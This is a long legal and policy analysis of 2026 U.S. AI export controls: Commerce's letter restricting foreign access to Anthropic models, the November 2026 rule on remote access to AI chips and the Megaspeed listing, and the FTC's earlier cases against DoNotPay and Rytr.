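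#### The section on emerging technologies

Congress set out two steps in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*. First, the President and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State identify technologies that are essential to national security. They must allow public comment and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would work. Commerce then controls the export of the technologies "identified pursuant to" that process. It can do this by writing a rule or, in the meantime, by telling a person that they need a license.

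An is-informed letter can therefore replace the rule in the second step, but the government must still complete the first. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had completed that step before treating the two models as an emerging technology. They cited the wrong paragraph for the public comment requirement, which is in subsection (a). If the government never identified these models, or a category that includes them, this ground fails.

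The same section directs Commerce to consider the destination and the likely users when deciding how strict a control should be, but Lutnick set the same requirement for Canada as for China.

#### The rule on military intelligence

BIS wrote section 744.22 in January 2021 to carry out ECRA's provisions on foreign military intelligence services, according to its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The rule covers military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and in countries on two EAR lists. BIS may inform a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," military intelligence in these countries.

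This ground suits Commerce better because it requires no interagency process beforehand and the item does not have to be on the list of controlled goods. The reference to diversion also lets BIS control exports to countries that are not named. If a distributor in Singapore is likely to pass chips to a Chinese intelligence service, BIS can require a license for the shipment to Singapore. AI accounts are easier to pass on than chips, and users can hide their location with cheap software.

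But a requirement that covers every foreign person in the world is hardly limited to "specific exports". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not say which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the claim of risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The diversion argument is plausible for an anonymous account opened from an unknown location, but weak for Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the company knows by name and whom Lutnick exempted two weeks later.

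#### Whether a model is controlled technology

Under ECRA, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The blueprint for a missile engine is technology because someone needs it to build the engine. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not identify any item that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with AI in mind.

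Rozenshtein considers the model weights the best fit, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would do little of what Lutnick wanted, because the weights stay on the servers when a customer uses the model. The license requirement would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. In June 2026 the EAR still contained the Biden administration's classification for weights, 4E091, but BIS had promised not to enforce it, and it would not have covered ordinary users.

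The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might be exempt from the EAR, because the regulations do not apply to software that its maker has already distributed widely. But Anthropic had given the public only answers from Fable 5, not copies of it. The defense would also be awkward for Anthropic because the company argues that its customers never receive the model.

#### Whether answering a query is an export

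BIS had addressed similar questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions. Mayer Brown says companies rely widely on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website.

- In January 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity is a service and is not by itself an export, as Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, summarizes it. Whoever uses the service to send controlled data abroad may still be an exporter.
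- In January 2011, BIS applied this to foreign staff. A foreign technician who maintains a provider's servers does not receive a deemed export of the customers' data stored there, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The technician may still need a license to see other controlled technology.
- In November 2014, BIS considered customers who use a program online without downloading it. DeButts (2014), an export lawyer, explains that BIS did not regard this as an export of the program to the user.

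The 2014 opinion is the closest to the Anthropic case. If a customer in Toronto can run a controlled engineering program on a server in Virginia without receiving an export, the same seems true of a customer who sends prompts to Fable 5 on that server.

BIS's rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion. A deemed export occurs only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. BIS explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The EAR's definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

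Commerce would likely counter that a model can be copied through its answers, a practice called distillation, so access to the answers is in effect access to the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. The Harvard essay uses the comparison with object code to reply that if the chance of reconstructing source code does not make object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer one. The reply is convincing for ordinary users, who send a few questions a day, but less so for someone who sends millions of queries to copy the model.

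Rozenshtein suggests another argument Commerce could make, based on what the models' answers contain. If Anthropic emailed a foreign customer a manual for building a controlled hacking tool, the email could be an export, and the same might be true if its model wrote the manual for the customer. The 2009 opinion does not rule this out, because the question BIS answered assumed that no controlled software or technology changed hands. But Commerce would have to show that particular answers contained controlled information, which a cake recipe clearly does not, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

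On balance, Commerce had a plausible case for controlling the weights and certain dangerous answers, but a weak one for controlling all use of the models. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented application of export law to the mere use of a model.

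The President's emergency economic powers are a possible alternative basis, and the Treasury has used them to restrict cloud services to Russia. But the law granting them protects "informational materials" from control, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. ECRA's section on emerging technologies contains the same exception, so Commerce may face the problem too. No court has decided whether an AI model's answers count as informational materials.

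### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the U.S. government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada, and it had been using Fable 5 to build its product. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and, while it was pending, said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

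In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the emergency powers law. It asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could treat another developer, such as OpenAI, the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

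Legion dropped the case within days of the news that Commerce had lifted the controls (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). The court never ruled on the directive, so Commerce can make the same legal claims again.

Legion would have struggled to win even if the controls had stayed in place. ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821) prevents a challenger from using that Act to argue that the evidence about Fable 5 was insufficient or that Commerce should have treated GPT-5.5 the same way.

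The remaining arguments are that the directive violated the Constitution and, closer to Legion's own argument, that Congress never gave Commerce this power. The exemption covers only "functions exercised under this subchapter", and Legion could have argued that an order outside ECRA is not such a function. A judge would have had to decide what counts as an export before knowing whether the exemption applied. Courts are cautious about such claims, especially in national security cases, but the mismatch between Lutnick's order and BIS's own opinions would have made this one stronger than most.

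### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said Commerce had not put the letter through an interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications but do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter.

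This is consistent with the EAR's rule on military intelligence, which lets BIS act alone in informing a company. It does not resolve the objection under 50 U.S.C. 4817. In that section, Congress required other departments to help identify the technology, though not to approve each letter.

The other departments had no formal part in ending the controls either. If Commerce had processed a license application from Anthropic, those departments could have reviewed it and appealed the decision. Lutnick instead removed the license requirement, for some recipients on June 26 and for everyone on June 30. He could therefore impose and lift the restrictions without a vote in any of the committees that settle export license disputes. Officials may have consulted each other informally, but Kessler did not describe any process like the one the NSC is meant to run.

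The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was the source of the warning. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether the letter resulted from a call by Jassy to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done this evaluation, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

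BIS used a legal power based on a technical judgment it does not make itself. This division of labor is sensible if CAISI reports its findings first and BIS then acts on them, but Kessler's answers do not show that this happened on June 12. The only public account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which wrote on June 30 that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards whose failure reportedly prompted the letter. CAISI may have had other concerns, or reached this view only during the talks, but it has not published an assessment that would settle the question.

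### The case for a fast power and the case against private letters

Supporters of the letter can argue that a government that waits for a public rule may act too late. Fable 5 had been available for three days when Lutnick wrote, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Hoefer, who sees serious arguments on both sides, says nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so officials may reasonably decide not to wait for certainty. A private letter also avoids drawing attention to a weakness before the developer has fixed it. The pressure also led Anthropic to build a new classifier and promise the government more access to its models within three weeks.

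The value of those results depends on how dangerous the bypass was. Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government might apply. It could control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could control any model with a sensitive capability, whether or not other models have it.

On the public evidence, Lutnick's decision is hard to justify under either test. If other models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claims, controlling Fable 5 did very little to stop an attacker. If the capability alone was enough to justify controls, Commerce should also have restricted GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models. It could not have done anything about Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Anthropic found had the same capability.

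The government's best answer is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. A bypass that unlocks a minor ability might later lead to one that unlocks the full hacking skill of Mythos 5, and a comparison with weaker models does not measure that danger. Anthropic admits that someone will probably find such a general bypass eventually, although nobody had by June 30. This argument supports close monitoring and quick repairs, but it supports shutting down the product only if the reported technique was a real step toward a general bypass. Anthropic denies that it was, and the government has not publicly shown that it was.

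Critics object most strongly to the process, in which customers who lost access had no say. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that Commerce acted on a third party's claim without published criteria or notice, and warns that any future administration could use the same tool against a company it dislikes. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Spencer Fane adds that the June 30 letter provides no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

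R Street also argues that the letter imposed the mandatory approval that Trump had disclaimed in his June order. The conflict is more political than legal, because Trump said that his order did not create a licensing system, but he did not give up Commerce's existing powers under ECRA.

The shutdown also harmed security, because organizations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost it for at least two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated to discover how much they depended on decisions in Washington.

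The need for speed can explain why Commerce gave no notice on June 12, but not why it had still published no standard by June 30, after more than two weeks of daily talks. Commerce could have kept the power to act quickly and added safeguards afterward, such as a written explanation, a deadline for review and a way for the company to contest the evidence. Some improvements would need no new law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, to publish technical thresholds for models of concern. Just Security recommends public guidance on what the threat was, how a company can address it and whether other models are likely to face the same treatment.

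Keith Self, a Republican, asked Kessler whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He still expected further rules on the release of frontier models.

#### Anthropic's position

Anthropic said on June 12 that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A few days earlier, Amodei had called for a power to stop models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favoritism. After the settlement, the company asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

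Anthropic had a large financial interest in how the public saw the episode. Bloomberg notes that it had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion. Anthropic ran the tests showing that other models could match Fable 5, and it alone reported CAISI's praise. Equal rules would also subject its competitors to the restrictions it had just accepted. Independent specialists support part of its account. R Street quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team had asked the model "questions normal defenders would ask AI". But neither Anthropic nor the government has released enough evidence for outsiders to check who was right about the risk.

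The case for Anthropic's proposed statutory process does not depend on who was right. Under the June 30 terms, the company must meet commitments whose details are secret, and Lutnick or his successor decides whether it has. Other developers have not agreed to such terms but face a similar threat. When Kessler was asked at the hearing whether the government could make the next company come forward, he said that developers are now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models released outside the June order's process, according to S&P Global. A developer that declines voluntary testing could therefore receive a letter without knowing beforehand what would prompt one.

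## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

The letter to Anthropic restricted who could use a finished model. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on the chips that developers need to train a model and run it for customers. A company that cannot buy or rent enough chips cannot train a frontier model. It can download an open-weight model, but it still needs chips to run it for large numbers of users. Chips are also easier to control than model weights, because a developer needs thousands of them and cannot copy them or send them over the internet.

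BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes. But Chinese companies that could not buy these chips could often rent them. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. A customer in Shenzhen can send data and instructions over the internet and get the results back while the chips stay in Malaysia.

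The rule, called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors," took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, although the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

### Earlier decisions on H20 and H200 chips

Trump and the Commerce Department made the main decisions about direct sales to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. That summer the administration agreed to grant licenses, and Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. In December he said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* attributes that decision to Trump and Lutnick and puts the government's share at 25 percent.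 In January 2026 BIS switched to case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the shipments of that product for use in the United States, and buyers must keep out unauthorized remote users.

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved licenses for 879,868 of these chips, about a quarter of the number that Nvidia and AMD had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures in November, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The figures do not show how many chips the companies received, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. BIS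 replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements for applicants.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if the exporter knows that they are going to a foreign data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These companies are headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, or have an ultimate parent that is. The requirement also applies to anyone abroad who passes the chips on. BIS reviews applications case by case, and National Law Review notes that the usual license exceptions are not available unless BIS provides otherwise.

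Under this control, where a customer is headquartered matters more than where it operates. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary counts toward the threshold, but a German company's Shanghai office does not.

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It would take about 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12 million, or about 380 of a newer chip with twice the TPP.

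Twelve million TPP, or about 760 H100s, is very little computing power for a frontier developer. A Chinese company that rented 760 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. WilmerHale also points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice 12 million TPP without a license as a small order.

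A low threshold makes it harder for a developer to assemble large amounts of computing power from many small rentals. It also covers customers who are not developing frontier AI, such as a Chinese carmaker that rents 800 chips to run a customer service program. The threshold is hard to reconcile with the H200 approvals, in which BIS allowed Tencent to buy nearly 200 times as many chips as a foreign data center may now rent to Chinese companies without a license. The best explanation is that data centers in Malaysia can offer newer chips that BIS does not let Chinese companies buy.

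#### What counts toward the threshold

BIS counts the computing power that companies from the listed countries receive, not the total size of the data center. It adds up the computing power they receive from "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by dividing its chips between two connected buildings. The table shows how section 744.24 applies to four possible arrangements for renting H100s to Chinese companies.

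| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | License needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 chips at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 400 chips at each of two unconnected sites | 6.3 million per site | No |
| 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 1,000 chips used only to recommend videos | 15.8 million | No, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS |

The last row reflects an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The system must be designed and used only for that purpose, and it cannot generate new content. The exemption could benefit Chinese social media companies and online retailers, which use such systems. The same chips can also train a chatbot, so BIS would have to rely largely on what the exporter and the data center reported about their use.

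The control covers computing power provided "to or for" a company, so using an intermediary does not remove the license requirement. In the introduction to the rule, BIS gives the example of a customer from another country that trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that companies must therefore do more checks on their customers. The rule could also affect AI developers. If a French company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and uses them to serve a model to Chinese businesses, the chip supplier may need a license. BIS can therefore restrict some access to models by controlling the chips that run them, even without a classification for model weights.

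### Duties of exporters and data centers

Exporters must obtain information about how the data center checks the customers who use the chips, including whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows the chips are for a restricted use, so the exporter cannot safely ship without a license.

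The obligations continue after delivery. If a data center in Thailand buys 2,000 chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorization. The operator is responsible even if another company imported the chips. The control also applies to data centers that American cloud companies run abroad.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a data center that applies on time but has no license when the 90 days end. It is also unclear what BIS will consider in its case-by-case review.

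BIS claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal before the new rule. An older part of the EAR, section 744.23, requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in a D:5 country or Macau. According to BIS, this includes chips in a data center where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. On that reading, a data center that has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company is below the new threshold but still needed a license for its chips. BIS urges companies that violated the older requirement to report themselves.

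Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Companies could dispute them by citing BIS's May 2025 guidance, which, as Mondaq summarized it, treated training models for Chinese customers only as a warning sign. Companies that investigated and found no prohibited use could reasonably have concluded that the work was allowed.

BIS has few people to check compliance with the rule. It employs fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including experts in semiconductors and enforcement. BIS has asked Congress for 290 more enforcement agents. Until it has them, BIS will rely heavily on Nvidia,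 server makers and data centers to investigate their own customers.

### The five countries and the United Arab Emirates

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the buyer will use them. BIS believes diversion is more likely through these countries than through most others. It reviews applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its export controls and cooperates with BIS.

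A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need this license if its supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can keep supplying its data centers in Malaysia with new chips under this exception, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license. Section 744.24 still applies if the American company rents more than 12 million TPP of that capacity to Chinese customers.

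Most summaries of the rule name only the five countries. Holland & Knight, writing after publication, also lists the United Arab Emirates, which the rule covers under a separate license requirement from the five. According to Legal 500, BIS kept the favorable terms it had given the UAE in July 2026. Most shipments there need a license that BIS presumes it will approve, and shipments for companies on an approved list need none.

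BIS can add more countries. According to The Vanguard USA, it has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that Commerce could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

### Whether ECRA reaches a computing service

Congress had considered giving BIS clear authority over remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to technology that foreign adversaries use through the cloud. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

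#### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading of ECRA, BIS needed that law to regulate remote access. ECRA covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip in Malaysia receives none of these. BIS had said much the same in its earlier advice on cloud computing. Lawler told the House that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. WilmerHale says BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought the statute had to change. On this view, BIS has used a rule about chips to regulate a service that Congress did not authorize it to regulate.

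#### The broad reading

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule, according to The Vanguard USA. Chips are physical goods, and BIS has long required licenses for goods based on how the recipient will use them. It can block a machine tool from going to a missile factory without claiming power over missile production in general. It can likewise block chips from going to a data center that will rent them to a Chinese developer. The earlier advice dealt with whether a cloud provider exports something to its customer and did not promise the provider a supply of American chips.

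On this reading, the unfinished bill proves little, because Congress may have wanted either to confirm a power that BIS already had or to give it a wider one. Section 744.24 does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips never leave the United States, but a law on remote access could.

#### Where each reading is stronger

The broad reading is convincing for new shipments, since the exporter is sending a controlled item abroad and knows how the recipient will use it. It is also plausible when a data center changes how it uses chips it already has. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so BIS did not have to create a new category of transaction.

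The narrow reading is stronger for the 90-day deadline. A data center that began renting chips to a Chinese company before November 19 does not export anything or change how it uses the chips by continuing the service. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition in the EAR such a license would lift. BIS can get around this problem by threatening future export restrictions, because it can refuse to let the operator buy more chips even if it has no power over the ones already installed. That threat will work on a data center that plans to expand, but much less well on one that already has all the chips it needs.

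A court may never decide between the two readings. ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act makes a lawsuit difficult, and a data center operator that wants future licenses has good reason not to sue the agency that grants them.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the NSC, but BIS issued the 132-page document in the name of its own head, Jeffrey Kessler.

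UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule and saw a possible breakdown in coordination between agencies. Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, who thought the wording suggested that others had pushed a reluctant Commerce Department to finish the rule. It also reports that the White House had ordered Commerce to act.

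The announcement is the best evidence so far of how power over export controls is divided in practice. Treasury and the NSC could decide what the rule would contain, but they needed BIS to give it legal force, because Treasury has no general authority to issue rules under ECRA and the NSC cannot bind a company. BIS had the legal power but could not block a policy it disliked once the White House insisted. In June, Commerce had used the same statute against Anthropic without any interagency review. The law gave Commerce similar freedom in both cases, so the difference was mainly whether the White House chose to intervene.

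The announcement warrants caution. It does not specify which parts Treasury wrote and which the NSC wrote, or whether BIS staff helped. Commerce also had a motive to emphasize other agencies' responsibility for a rule that could anger China and hurt American chip sales. The NSC may not have been a neutral coordinator either, because Marco Rubio still ran both the NSC staff and the State Department in June, and the State Department wanted tougher action against Megaspeed.

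On November 16, the day after the announcement, Trump said he understood both sides of the dispute between Treasury and Commerce and would make a decision. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, WOKV reports. By November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considered the matter settled. He said the proper restrictions were in place and the government did not need to further limit sales of older Nvidia chips to China.

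### The dispute over Megaspeed

Bessent and Lutnick had been arguing about China for some time before the rule. On November 11, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about his failure to act on a suspected diversion of chips. In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), sources said that Trump had approved action three times while Lutnick stalled. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, but Bessent soon made a similar complaint in public.

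The company was Megaspeed, which Commerce had begun investigating in 2024 over whether it was diverting Nvidia chips to China. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), which summarizes a joint statement by the two departments. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with U.S. export controls.

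The case became a public scandal in November 2026 after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). U.S. authorities suspect her of spying for China, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). China calls the accusation groundless, and the attorney general has said the Justice Department has not confirmed it. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 after Trump intervened.

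#### Who could put Megaspeed on the Entity List

Bessent wanted Commerce to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign companies and people who need a license to receive American goods and technology. He told CNBC on November 13 that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the U.S. Trade Representative had supported this "for months". He added, "But Commerce has the pen, Commerce BIS has the pen" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*).

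Formally, the End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add, and under the EAR it can do so by majority vote. Its members are officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. If State, Defense and the Treasury all took part and supported the listing, they would have had three of the five votes.

Bessent's complaint suggests that this majority had little effect unless Commerce, which chairs the committee and issues the rules through BIS, brought the case to a vote and published the result. The committee's discussions are private, so the public does not know whether the departments ever formally proposed Megaspeed before November. If they did not, they share some responsibility for the delay.

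Lutnick may have waited because a listing could have damaged a fragile truce with China, as Trump suggested, or interfered with the criminal investigation. The President can legitimately weigh the concern about China, but if Trump really had approved tougher action three times, the decision was not Lutnick's to make. The investigation is a weak reason for a long delay because Megaspeed had known about it since the inspection in June 2025. Megaspeed was also not a special case, since Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026.

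#### The listing and its effect

On November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a license for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not claim that diversion had occurred. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba calls the listing of its subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions a mistake and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

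McGuire questioned whether the listing would do much, because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan and BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends an Entity List entry to more goods made abroad with American technology. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that another BIS rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The listing therefore matters for those chips, because BIS now presumes it will refuse a license. Under the November rule alone, Megaspeed would still have needed a license for Singapore or Malaysia, but BIS would have reviewed it case by case. McGuire's criticism is stronger for less powerful foreign-made chips, which the other rule may not cover.

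### Investigations since the rule

Lutnick kept his job after Reuters reported on November 12 that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. Trump said on November 16 that he was not considering a replacement. On November 20, Commerce's inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the handling of the Megaspeed case.

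Republicans have also put pressure on Commerce. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced it to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days, and after the listing he said the department still had to explain the delay. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, arranged for Lutnick to testify on December 10. Lutnick withdrew, and Scott threatened on December 1 to compel him to appear. That night the White House said Lutnick would testify, but it had set no new date by the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026). Scott also called Kessler to testify and told Commerce to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. He can hold the hearing as chairman only until January, when Democrats will take control of the Senate.

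## The FTC's earlier AI cases and its part in the dispute over state laws

The FTC's work on AI concerns what companies tell people in the United States and how their products affect them. Since 2023 the commission has brought cases over false advertising, questioned large developers about their chatbots and, on Trump's instructions, proposed a policy on state AI laws. It has also reversed its position on whether a developer is responsible when customers misuse its product.

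### DoNotPay and false claims about AI

In September 2024, when Biden's appointee Lina Khan chaired the commission, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers who promised that AI would help their customers earn an income from online stores. Another was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer".

DoNotPay told customers that they could use its chatbot to sue for assault without a lawyer and to produce valid legal documents. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the customer's email address.

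According to the FTC's complaint, DoNotPay never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and it employed no lawyers to check the results. The FTC did not have to find a customer who had lost a case because of a bad document, because it takes any factual claim about how well a product works to imply that the company has a reasonable basis for it. Without tests, DoNotPay had no such basis, even if some of its documents were good.

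The company settled, agreeing to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It also may not claim without evidence that its service performs as well as a human professional. Commissioners from both parties supported the case, and the FTC made the order final in February 2025, after Trump took office.

The FTC could obtain the payment despite the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision because a company can agree in a settlement to pay money that the FTC would struggle to win in court. The sum would be negligible for a frontier developer. The order matters more, because DoNotPay now risks a civil penalty each time it violates its terms.

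The same reasoning would apply to a developer that advertised a model as safe against misuse without having tested it. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group for media and technology policy, points out that the FTC later cited its cases over deceptive AI marketing as background for its proposed policy on state laws. The proposed policy goes well beyond those cases.

### Rytr and misuse by customers

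The fifth case in the sweep was against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Subscribers could choose from dozens of types of text, including emails, blog posts and "Testimonial & Review". The FTC alleged that the review option added specific details that the subscriber had never provided. For instance, someone who typed little more than the name of a dog shampoo could get a review in which a happy owner wrote that their dog now shed less hair.

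The FTC used two legal theories to hold Rytr responsible for reviews its subscribers might post. It needed such a theory because Rytr had not lied to its own customers, and shoppers could be misled only if a subscriber posted a review written with the tool.

The first theory was that Rytr gave its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this doctrine, a company breaks Section 5 if it supplies others with the materials to deceive the public, as a printer might by selling false labels to a food company. Under the second theory, unfairness, the FTC argued that the feature was likely to harm shoppers and honest businesses by filling the market with false reviews, and that it had little or no legitimate benefit. Some subscribers had used it to produce hundreds of reviews, and a few had produced tens of thousands.

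The commissioners voted 3–2 to bring the case. Rytr settled without paying anything but agreed not to sell any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials.

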